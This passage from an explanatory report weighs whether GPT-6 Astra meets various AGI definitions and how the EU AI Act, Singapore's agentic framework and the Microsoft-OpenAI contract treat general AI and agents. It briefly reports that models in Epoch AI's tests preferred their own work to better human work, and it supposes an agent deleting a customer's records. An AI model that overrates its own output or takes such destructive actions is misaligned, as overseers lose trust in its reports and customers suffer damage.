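| Performance | Results on tasks | Passed |
| Economic | Replacing human work | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers |
| Capability scheme | A system's place in a classification of abilities | Not passed |
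| Psychometric | A profile of mental abilities | Not passed |
| Skill acquisition | How efficiently a system learns | Not passed |
| Deflationary | Nothing, since it rejects the question | No verdict |

The claim passed under only one approach, performance, and the word "many" made that easier, because a system can beat an educated adult at many tasks and still fail at many others. If the claim had said "nearly all", it would have been much harder to pass even on performance.

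One person chose, grouped and scored the definitions, and Aguilera Briones says independent scorers still need to try the procedure. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and some of it is badly out of date. For skill acquisition, the paper cites a 2025 competition entry that solved 24% of a private set of ARC puzzles. OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because competition entries must use much less computing power, but the verdict clearly needs another look. The method is still useful, and the same claim can be tested against the main definitions again with evidence about Astra.

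### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) presents this definition alongside the launch claim. Governance researcher Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that claims people were making about Astra had serious flaws when judged by OpenAI's own definitions. Of the three conditions in the charter's definition, Astra comes closest to meeting the first, high autonomy.

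Astra is more autonomous than a chat model. In OpenAI's demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. But OpenAI designed it to wait for the user's answer before making consequential decisions. Since OpenAI could remove that restriction without improving the model, it makes more sense to read "highly autonomous" as a claim about what Astra could do unsupervised.

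The second condition is to outperform humans. OpenAI's launch results provide little evidence on whether Astra does, because nearly all of them compare it with other models. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 41.4% on AutomationBench and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. These were the highest scores OpenAI listed for each test, but a model can outscore other models and still be much worse than the people who do the job.

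Agents' Last Exam is probably the most relevant of the three. The College Fix reports that it contains more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, including finance, law and manufacturing. In the original study, which predates Astra, leading models failed at least three-quarters of the test, and every agent scored 0% on the hardest tier. Claude Fable 5 was one of those models, but it scores 48.7% in OpenAI's table. The two results must come from different versions of the test or different scoring rules, so Astra's 59.3% doesn't show whether it can do any of the hardest tasks.

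The third condition is "most economically valuable work", which the charter doesn't limit to work at a computer. Suppose physical work makes up a share f of the total value, and a system can do none of it. To outperform people at half of all work, it would have to outperform them at a share of the rest equal to

0.5 / (1 − f).

If 40% of economically valuable work is physical, a system that can do only non-physical work would have to outperform humans at more than 83% of that work to meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming them at most economically valuable work. METR avoids this problem by defining AGI in terms of non-physical work only, but OpenAI's charter makes no such exception.

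Benchmarks rarely try to represent the whole economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, finance and biology, where they expect the best AI to be most valuable. They deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate. This selection is sensible for tracking the best models, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could do most economically valuable work.

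The public evidence doesn't support the claim that Astra is AGI as the charter defines it. Astra is a strong agent, but nobody has shown that it outperforms people at most work.

### A test on real work

Epoch AI has tried a more direct approach by testing whether AI could replace its own staff. Its researchers give models tasks that come up regularly there, such as planning research projects, designing graphics and drafting short articles. They grade the results by the standards they apply to human work.

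Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a round of testing in October that covered six models and 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place with an average score of 65%. The question was in effect whether AI could automate Epoch AI's jobs, and Epoch AI answered "not yet".

The November round included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six reached the standard for an Epoch AI employee on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would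 make it risky to let them decide when a job is finished.

A model that scores 65% can't necessarily do 65% of the job. An article might earn two-thirds of its marks for correct calculations, clear charts and good sentences, but an editor would still have to send it back if it missed the main finding. Someone would need to know the subject well enough to notice the mistake, which is most of what Epoch AI pays its researchers to do.

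Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, although they were 17 points apart on real work. Hong and colleagues give three general reasons why results on benchmarks and real work can differ. Researchers often design benchmarks to measure progress over earlier AI instead of comparing AI with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the test. Epoch AI's own tasks require models to find the relevant context and deal with complications, which many benchmarks remove.

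Epoch AI is a small research group with unusual work, so its test doesn't represent nursing, accounting or most other jobs. Its standard may also be higher than many employers'. A company that needs a quick first draft might accept work that Epoch AI would reject, especially if it arrives in minutes. Still, a system that outperformed humans at most valuable work should be able to do at least some of these tasks to an employee's standard.

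### Matching an educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI focuses less on jobs and more on mental abilities. Astra has no published score on their scale, though it would probably do much better than GPT-5.

GPT-6 Astra's memory may still disqualify it as AGI, unless its notes count as long-term storage. Brockman told Stratechery that a system must be able to learn from its user and adapt, and that whether it keeps memories in its weights or on a "scratchpad" is a detail. His interviewer, Ben Thompson, had suggested that continuous learning might be the real threshold for AGI.

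Brockman's argument is reasonable if the notes serve the same function as memory. A worker who forgets every conversation but keeps an excellent diary could manage many jobs. But a diary may help less with skills hard to put into words, such as judging which of two designs a client will prefer. A test over several weeks would show whether a model with notes improves with practice as a person does.

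Aguilera Briones points out that phrases like "better than the average human" also depend on unstated decisions about which people, tasks and conditions to compare. These decisions matter for Astra because its abilities are uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra has the highest overall score on Epoch AI's index, 166, and a record 170 for mathematics, but that its software engineering score of 164 is below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

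*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes the view of Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that an AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities and be reasonably consistent in them. Walsh's comparison with an eight-year-old tests the same idea. One silly mistake wouldn't prove much, because educated adults make them too, but if Astra couldn't do a whole kind of task that most children can, that would be a serious gap. On this definition the claim is unproven, mainly for lack of a full set of tests.

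### Learning any human skill

The evidence that GPT-6 Astra is AGI is strongest under ARC Prize's definition, which requires a system to learn any human skill as efficiently as a person. That evidence is Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness.

However, the definition requires efficiency at *any* human skill, and the games test only a few. They have no words, other people or time pressure, so they don't test whether a system can learn from a boss's vague complaint or change a plan because a colleague is ill. ARC Prize itself warns that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 isn't proof of AGI.

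Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, thinks the largest remaining gap is invention. According to Bauschard, Knoop believes Astra can make sense of an unfamiliar environment and work towards a goal in it, but hasn't shown that it can come up with new concepts and research programmes as people do. ARC Prize plans to test this in ARC-AGI-4. Hassabis has suggested a harder test, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1910 would have to discover general relativity. Few people could pass it, so it is a better test of exceptional intelligence than of ordinary human generality.

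Another question is which experience counts. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to consume the entire internet, and should learn better than people from far less reading. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than 100,000 times as much. OpenAI hasn't published the figure for Astra, but it is unlikely to be smaller.

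Astra can learn as efficiently as a person if the comparison starts when it first sees a game, but people are still far ahead if its training is included. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes prior experience into account, so it partly supports Bach's objection. But people also benefit from evolution, which prepared their brains for objects, space and other people, and this benefit is hard to measure in tokens. Astra passes an impressive test of learning in unfamiliar games, but the test is much narrower than the definition.

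### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

In late 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on how many of ten tasks AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight, which both men would also regard as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus pointed to these tasks in his reply to Huang. The table paraphrases them and adds the most relevant evidence about Astra from OpenAI's launch post and the AGI Society's review.

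| Task | Evidence for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | No score at launch |
| Understand a new novel beyond its literal text | Finds details in very long texts (96–100%), which is a much easier skill |
| Write accurate, engaging biographies | No score at launch |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Strong: near-perfect on ARC-AGI-3, though its games are simple and turn-based |
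| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Praise from the legal AI company Harvey, but no score |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is far from reliable |
| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | No score at launch |
| Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | No score at launch |
| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries | New results on gaps between prime numbers, but nothing on that scale |
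| Turn any written mathematical proof into a form a computer can check | Strong: formalised a major new proof |

There is good evidence that Astra can do two of the tasks and partial evidence for several more, which is well short of eight. But many of the gaps exist because no one has tested Astra on the task, not because it failed. A panel of film viewers or lawyers could run some of the missing tests fairly quickly.

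The pass mark of eight out of ten is also very demanding, because three of the tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. A system that did the other seven perfectly would still fail unless it also managed one of these, which very few people ever do. This supports Forrester's complaint that some of the tasks look more like superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage don't say that a system scoring below eight can't be AGI, though, so failing their test would be weaker evidence against AGI than passing would be for it. Marcus also co-wrote, with 32 others, the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires only the abilities of an educated adult.

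Most of the tasks don't require a system to act. Apart from the games and the scientific discoveries, the other eight call for answers, writing, code or formal proofs. A purely generative system could therefore reach the pass mark in principle, but it would fail the standard in OpenAI's charter because it wasn't highly autonomous. Both standards are demanding, but only the charter's requires general intelligence to be agentic.

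### Results from other OpenAI models

The major proof in the last row is for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved it. Astra then formalised and checked the proof, which is the last task in the table. AGI Society stresses that the internal model was more capable than Astra, so the proof isn't evidence that Astra could have found it.

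The AGI Society applies the same rule to other tests. Its table lists only "Prior GPT evidence" for the Turing test and for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a system can create something its designers can't explain from its design. A newer model will often be at least as good as an older one, but Lee's figures show that a model can lead overall and still trail on one kind of work. The rule also applies to bad results, so GPT-6.2 Astra's November scores don't show what GPT-6 Astra can do. The October round is better evidence.

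Huang credited Astra, and if the claim is about Astra, a discovery by another model can't support it. One could argue separately that several OpenAI models together might qualify as AGI even if none did alone, because the charter refers to "systems". That would resemble Drexler's collection of services.

### Was AGI already here in 2023?

About three years before Brockman and Huang made their claim, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued that language models were already AGI. In their 2023 essay, they reasoned that people could use the models for an open-ended range of tasks that nobody had trained them to do. They compared the models to ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945 that was slow and awkward but that people now recognise as an early general-purpose computer.

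On this view, a 2023 chatbot that gives poor answers about both contract law and boilers is already general, and later models are better at the same broad range of tasks. Astra easily qualifies, but so do hundreds of other models, so "AGI has arrived" is no longer news. This definition also isn't what most people mean by AGI, since METR's common definition and the others above all require a certain level of ability.

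Goertzel doesn't think Astra has reached AGI. He uses it, and told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. Doing the same work faster is a considerable economic benefit and would count for a lot under OpenAI's charter, but Goertzel doesn't equate it with general intelligence.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus made a broader objection before Astra's release. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that people confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which was the original point of AGI. Epoch AI's results support this. The objection is weaker against ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize designed to measure flexibility, but its games are small, orderly environments compared with an office.

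Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects a different part of the claim. He denies that even human intelligence is general. People are good at the tasks that evolution and daily life prepared them for, and they hardly notice the rest. Counting possible tasks makes his point clearer. Suppose a task is to answer yes or no after looking at n switches, each on or off. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns of switches, and each can have either answer, so there are

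2^(2ⁿ)

different rules one might have to learn. With only 60 switches, listing an arbitrary rule would take 2⁶⁰ answers, or about 10¹⁸. A human brain has at most about 10¹⁵ connections, so it couldn't store most of these rules at all. It can learn only those with some pattern that makes them shorter.

Hassabis answered LeCun in December 2025 by distinguishing general intelligence from universal intelligence. Nobody needs to learn random rules for 60 switches, and people can still learn chess, surgery and quantum physics. This seems the better use of "general", and it is close to that of Goertzel, who accepts that no real system can be totally general. LeCun's argument shows that the human range of abilities is not a natural threshold, but it is still possible to test whether Astra covers that range.

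### Should researchers drop the term?

If the same system passes under one definition and fails under another, the term AGI may not be worth keeping. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that the field should stop treating AGI as its guiding goal. They think the word makes researchers and companies appear to be working towards one thing when they want different things. They also think it lets developers put off difficult decisions about what a system is for, because a general system is supposed to handle everything. They want researchers to state more specific goals, pursue several of them and involve more people in choosing them.

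The September claims illustrate the first problem. Brockman, Huang, Marcus and Knoop were all discussing AGI, but a reader who wanted to know whether Astra could do a legal secretary's job would have learned very little from any of them. Astra's 65% score on Epoch AI's own tasks is much more useful to an employer than the claim that AGI has arrived.

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied to this kind of criticism by arguing that a real destination also looks vaguer from close by. From far away, a city is a single point on the map. A driver who gets near it passes farms, warehouses and suburbs, and the city exists even though there may be no exact place where it begins. Similarly, "human-level AI" seemed clear enough when no system was anywhere near it, and people had to ask which humans and which tasks only when some systems came close.

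Irving's comparison shows that vagueness alone is a poor reason to drop the term, but it works less well if the definitions describe different kinds of system. A system that learns games as efficiently as a person might be quite different from one that replaces most workers. Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence about abilities won't settle the matter, because the definitions reflect different ideas of what counts as an achievement.

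If the definitions of AGI describe closely related abilities, models that meet one should soon meet most of the others. Models could pass some and fail others for years if the definitions describe separate abilities, depending on what companies train them to do. Bauschard, who called Astra "proto-AGI" the day after its release, thinks teachers shouldn't wait to find out, because a system can upset the assumptions behind homework and exams long before it satisfies every definition.

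## The EU AI Act: a legal category of general AI defined partly by what it generates

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, doesn't use the term AGI. It regulates "general-purpose AI models", a much larger group. Researchers can leave the meaning of AGI open, but companies have to know whether the Act applies to their products. The usual test for whether a model is general-purpose depends partly on what it can generate.

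### A test for generality

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can serve as a component of many different products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release. It doesn't require a model to match human ability, take actions or choose its own goals. It also doesn't explicitly require a model to generate anything, although the Act's preamble gives large generative models as a typical example.

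The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decided that it couldn't list them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test with two conditions. A model normally counts as general-purpose if

- its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication, and
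- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

For a typical language model, training compute is roughly

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable strengths of the network's connections) and D is the number of training tokens. A model with one billion parameters would reach 10²³ after about 17 trillion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³. It would have passed the test, so the legal standard for "general" is far below most definitions of AGI.

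Compute is easy to estimate, but the European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality. It measures the amount of training but not its variety, and a developer could use 10²⁴ operations to train a model on chess alone. The second condition, which concerns what the model generates, partly corrects for this. The Commission argues that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output supports such a wide range of abilities. This is close to Agüera y Arcas's argument about language models.

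The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the test as "not an absolute rule". A model that meets both conditions is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails the test still qualifies if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The table applies the test to five models. The first four all used 10²⁴ FLOP in training.

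| Model | Enough compute? | Generates a listed kind of content? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model trained on varied text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image generator that works from text | Yes | Yes | Normally, though its range is narrower |
| Speech transcriber | Yes | Yes, since it writes text | No, if it can only transcribe |
| Chess engine | Yes | No | No |
| Language model trained with 10²² FLOP | No | Yes | No, unless it is competent at a wide range of tasks |

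Generating text is not enough to put a model in the category. The speech transcriber passes the simple test, and only the exception for narrow models excludes it. The image generator is less clear-cut. It makes only pictures, but the Commission thinks the variety of possible pictures lets it do many distinct tasks.

The Commission doesn't follow the second condition exactly in its examples. It treats a model that sharpens images as passing the test, although the model starts from a picture, not text. Either way, the model isn't general-purpose, because it is too narrow.

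Generation isn't strictly necessary either. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI includes an inference machine that returns only probabilities. That machine would fail the second condition however broad its knowledge. A model that could control a robot through hundreds of household jobs but produced only movements would also fail. Both could still qualify under the exception for broadly competent models, but their developers would have to apply the Act's original wording, with no simple way to do so. The test therefore works best for the kind of general AI that companies already sell.

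The Commission's AI Office considered benchmarks, the obvious way to test abilities directly, "too immature" to classify models reliably when the Commission consulted on a draft in April 2025, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The later ARC-AGI-3 results support that caution, since Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. The draft also set the compute threshold at 10²². The Commission raised it tenfold because it decided that the smaller models it had used as examples, which came from academic and non-profit research groups, were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

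### Duties on models and duties on content

A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, give developers the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter rules apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for generality. Providers of these models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break any of these rules.

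Generated content has separate rules in Article 50, which don't depend on generality. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who has to do what:

- The provider of a system that talks to people must make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- The provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
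- An organisation that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose this. The same applies to AI text it publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

(A fourth duty covers systems that recognise emotions or sort people by physical characteristics.)

The duties for general-purpose models therefore don't apply to a narrow music generator, but its provider must still mark the songs. Someone who uses an image generator to put a deepfake of their family on a Christmas card doesn't have to label it, because the Act exempts purely personal use. The generator's provider must still ensure that the image carries a mark.

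These duties apply to systems and not explicitly to models. EU law thus usually classifies *models* by whether they are general and *systems* by whether they generate content. A company that provides both may have duties for each.

### How the Act covers agents

The Act doesn't mention AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that they are not a separate category because the existing definitions cover them. The definition that accompanies *Recital 100* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes an AI system as machine-based and designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". This covers both a chatbot that waits for every instruction and an agent that works alone for hours. Most agents also contain a general-purpose model. *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the EU's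 technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in April 2026 that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems.

This approach has a practical advantage, because nobody has to settle what counts as an agent to apply the Act.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed several deadlines and banned AI systems made to create sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's explanation of how the Act covers agents includes the new deadlines and still treats agents under the general definitions. But the Commission calls its thinking on them "only preliminary", and has invited bids for work on testing agents' safety and security.

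The transparency rules are the most specific about agents. Under the Commission's July 2026 guidelines, an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the ferry agent emails the ferry company to ask for a refund and an employee replies, the agent must identify itself as an AI acting for the passenger. If it only exchanges data with the company's booking software, there is nobody to inform. Providers often can't predict whether an agent will deal with a person, so they must design it to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. The law firm William Fry calls this a "decisively agentic reading" of Article 50.

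Other rules depend on what a system is for. The Act sets stricter requirements for systems intended for high-risk uses, including some in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises the Commission's draft guidance from May, under which a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk if the employer relies mainly on its scores, while one that checks a job advert for discriminatory wording is not. This distinction applies whether or not the tools are agents.

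A general agent is harder to classify because it has no single purpose, so the draft guidance relies on how the provider describes it. If a company advertises an agent as suitable for almost any office work and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk. The company can avoid this by excluding those uses in its instructions and marketing, without changing the agent's abilities. However, Mayer Brown notes that duties can pass from the provider to the organisation that uses the system. Without this transfer, an employer could ignore the instructions and have the agent rank applicants, and nobody would be responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements.

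The July amendments moved the start date of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. A driverless taxi is one of the most autonomous systems in commercial use, but it would mostly come under separate EU vehicle law.

Agentic use also affects how the Act regulates models. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, and its autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Providers of these models must consider how people might use them as agents. This is difficult because a model's abilities depend on harnesses that other companies may not have built yet.

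Training a chat model to be a better agent doesn't necessarily create a new model in law. The Commission treats the result as the same model if the original provider does the training. Another company that does the training takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most later training uses far less than that, so a company could probably make an open model a much better agent, as DeepSWE's developers did, without becoming the provider of a new model.

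The AI Act is only part of the law that applies to agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that providers of agents also face other EU rules, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability. An agent that deletes a customer's records might therefore break other laws even if it meets every requirement of the AI Act.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore did write separate recommendations for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026) calls it the world's first governance framework designed specifically for agents that can plan, reason and act autonomously.

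According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework treats agents differently from other generative AI because they can change databases, process transactions and make payments. These abilities make both access to sensitive data and unauthorised actions more serious. For example, an agent that gets a bank balance wrong might transfer money based on that error, rather than just give bad information as a chatbot would.

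The framework also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. This is a particular problem if human approval is the main safeguard.

Its recommendations cover four areas, which Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises. The examples in the second column apply them to the ferry agent.

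| Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks first and limit the agent's powers | Let it spend up to $100 and give it no access to other accounts |
| Make people accountable at critical points | Have a named employee approve non-refundable tickets |
| Use technical controls throughout the agent's life | Test it before release, then log and monitor its purchases |
| Help users take responsibility | Tell them what it can do and train them to check its work |

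Three of these recommendations would still make sense for a chatbot, but a spending limit is useful only if the system can spend.

Booking a ferry isn't a high-risk use, so the EU AI Act requires the agent to identify itself to people but doesn't specifically limit what it can buy. Singapore's framework addresses such limits directly, but it is voluntary. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations in Singapore nevertheless remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they built or bought them. The framework may therefore influence what courts and customers expect of a careful company, even though it carries no fines.

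### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI had a harder drafting problem than the EU, because their agreement depended on AGI itself. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology from then on. The companies therefore needed a way to determine when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and the definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for that.

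According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), documents reported in 2024 showed that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This is more precise than the charter, but it measures profit rather than ability. A narrow system for choosing advertisements could pass if it were profitable enough, while a system with the full range of human abilities could fail if it cost too much to run or if competitors drove down its price.

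In October 2025 the companies added a panel of independent experts, which would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) lists what depended on this:

- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.
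- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products would continue until 2032 in either case, even for models built after AGI. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, so it made sense to let outsiders decide. But OpenAI's announcement didn't define AGI, so even an independent panel would have had no standard for which jobs to test or how many a system had to do.

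The panel arrangement lasted about six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and how it would be verified hadn't changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft published the same terms. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and Brockman said much the same at Astra's launch.

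The companies solved the problem by replacing AGI in their contract with dates and a payment limit, which they can check without testing any AI. That works for a contract about money, but a regulator can't do the same because it has to decide which products need safeguards as well as when the rules start.

### Model, system or use?

One model can write an essay, run an agent and work in hundreds of fields, so generative, agentic and general AI aren't separate legal groups of products. The EU instead applies rules at three levels. The table shows how these rules would affect three products built on the same general-purpose model.

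| Product | Rules for the model | Rules for interaction and content | High-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that writes and makes images | The same model duties apply to its provider | Tell users it is AI, and mark what it generates | No, if the provider excludes high-risk uses |
| An agent that buys ferry tickets | The same | Identify itself, and its owner, to people it contacts | No |
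| An agent that ranks job applicants | The same | Identify itself, and the employer, if it contacts applicants | Yes, from December 2027, if the employer relies mainly on its rankings |

Regulating the model makes sense when a weakness would affect every product built on it. If a model readily helps people make a biological weapon, it is much more efficient for its developer to fix this once than for a thousand other companies to try, and many of them couldn't retrain the model anyway. But the developer doesn't know every tool that other companies will connect to the model. Compute thresholds also become less accurate as developers learn to get the same ability from less training compute.

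Rules for the whole system can take account of its tools, memory and permissions. They are well suited to setting a spending limit or requiring a notice that the user is talking to an AI. However, a customer can add a tool after buying the system, and the original provider may never find out.

Regulating AI by its use addresses harm most directly. A rejected job applicant needs protection from a bad ranking whether an agent, a fixed workflow or a simple scoring program produced it. This approach works well if a product has a stable purpose, as a medical scanner does, but the same general agent can book travel and rank job applicants. A rule based on the provider's description of such a product may protect people less than one based on what the organisation using it actually does with it.

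The EU is probably right to use all three levels, even though this makes the law complicated. The law's main gap is at the middle level, where an agent can take damaging actions that don't count as high-risk. The EU could fill this gap by requiring limits or approval for any system that can make large payments or delete important records. Such a rule wouldn't need a definition of "agent", and it would also cover a fixed workflow that pays invoices automatically, which could lose just as much money.
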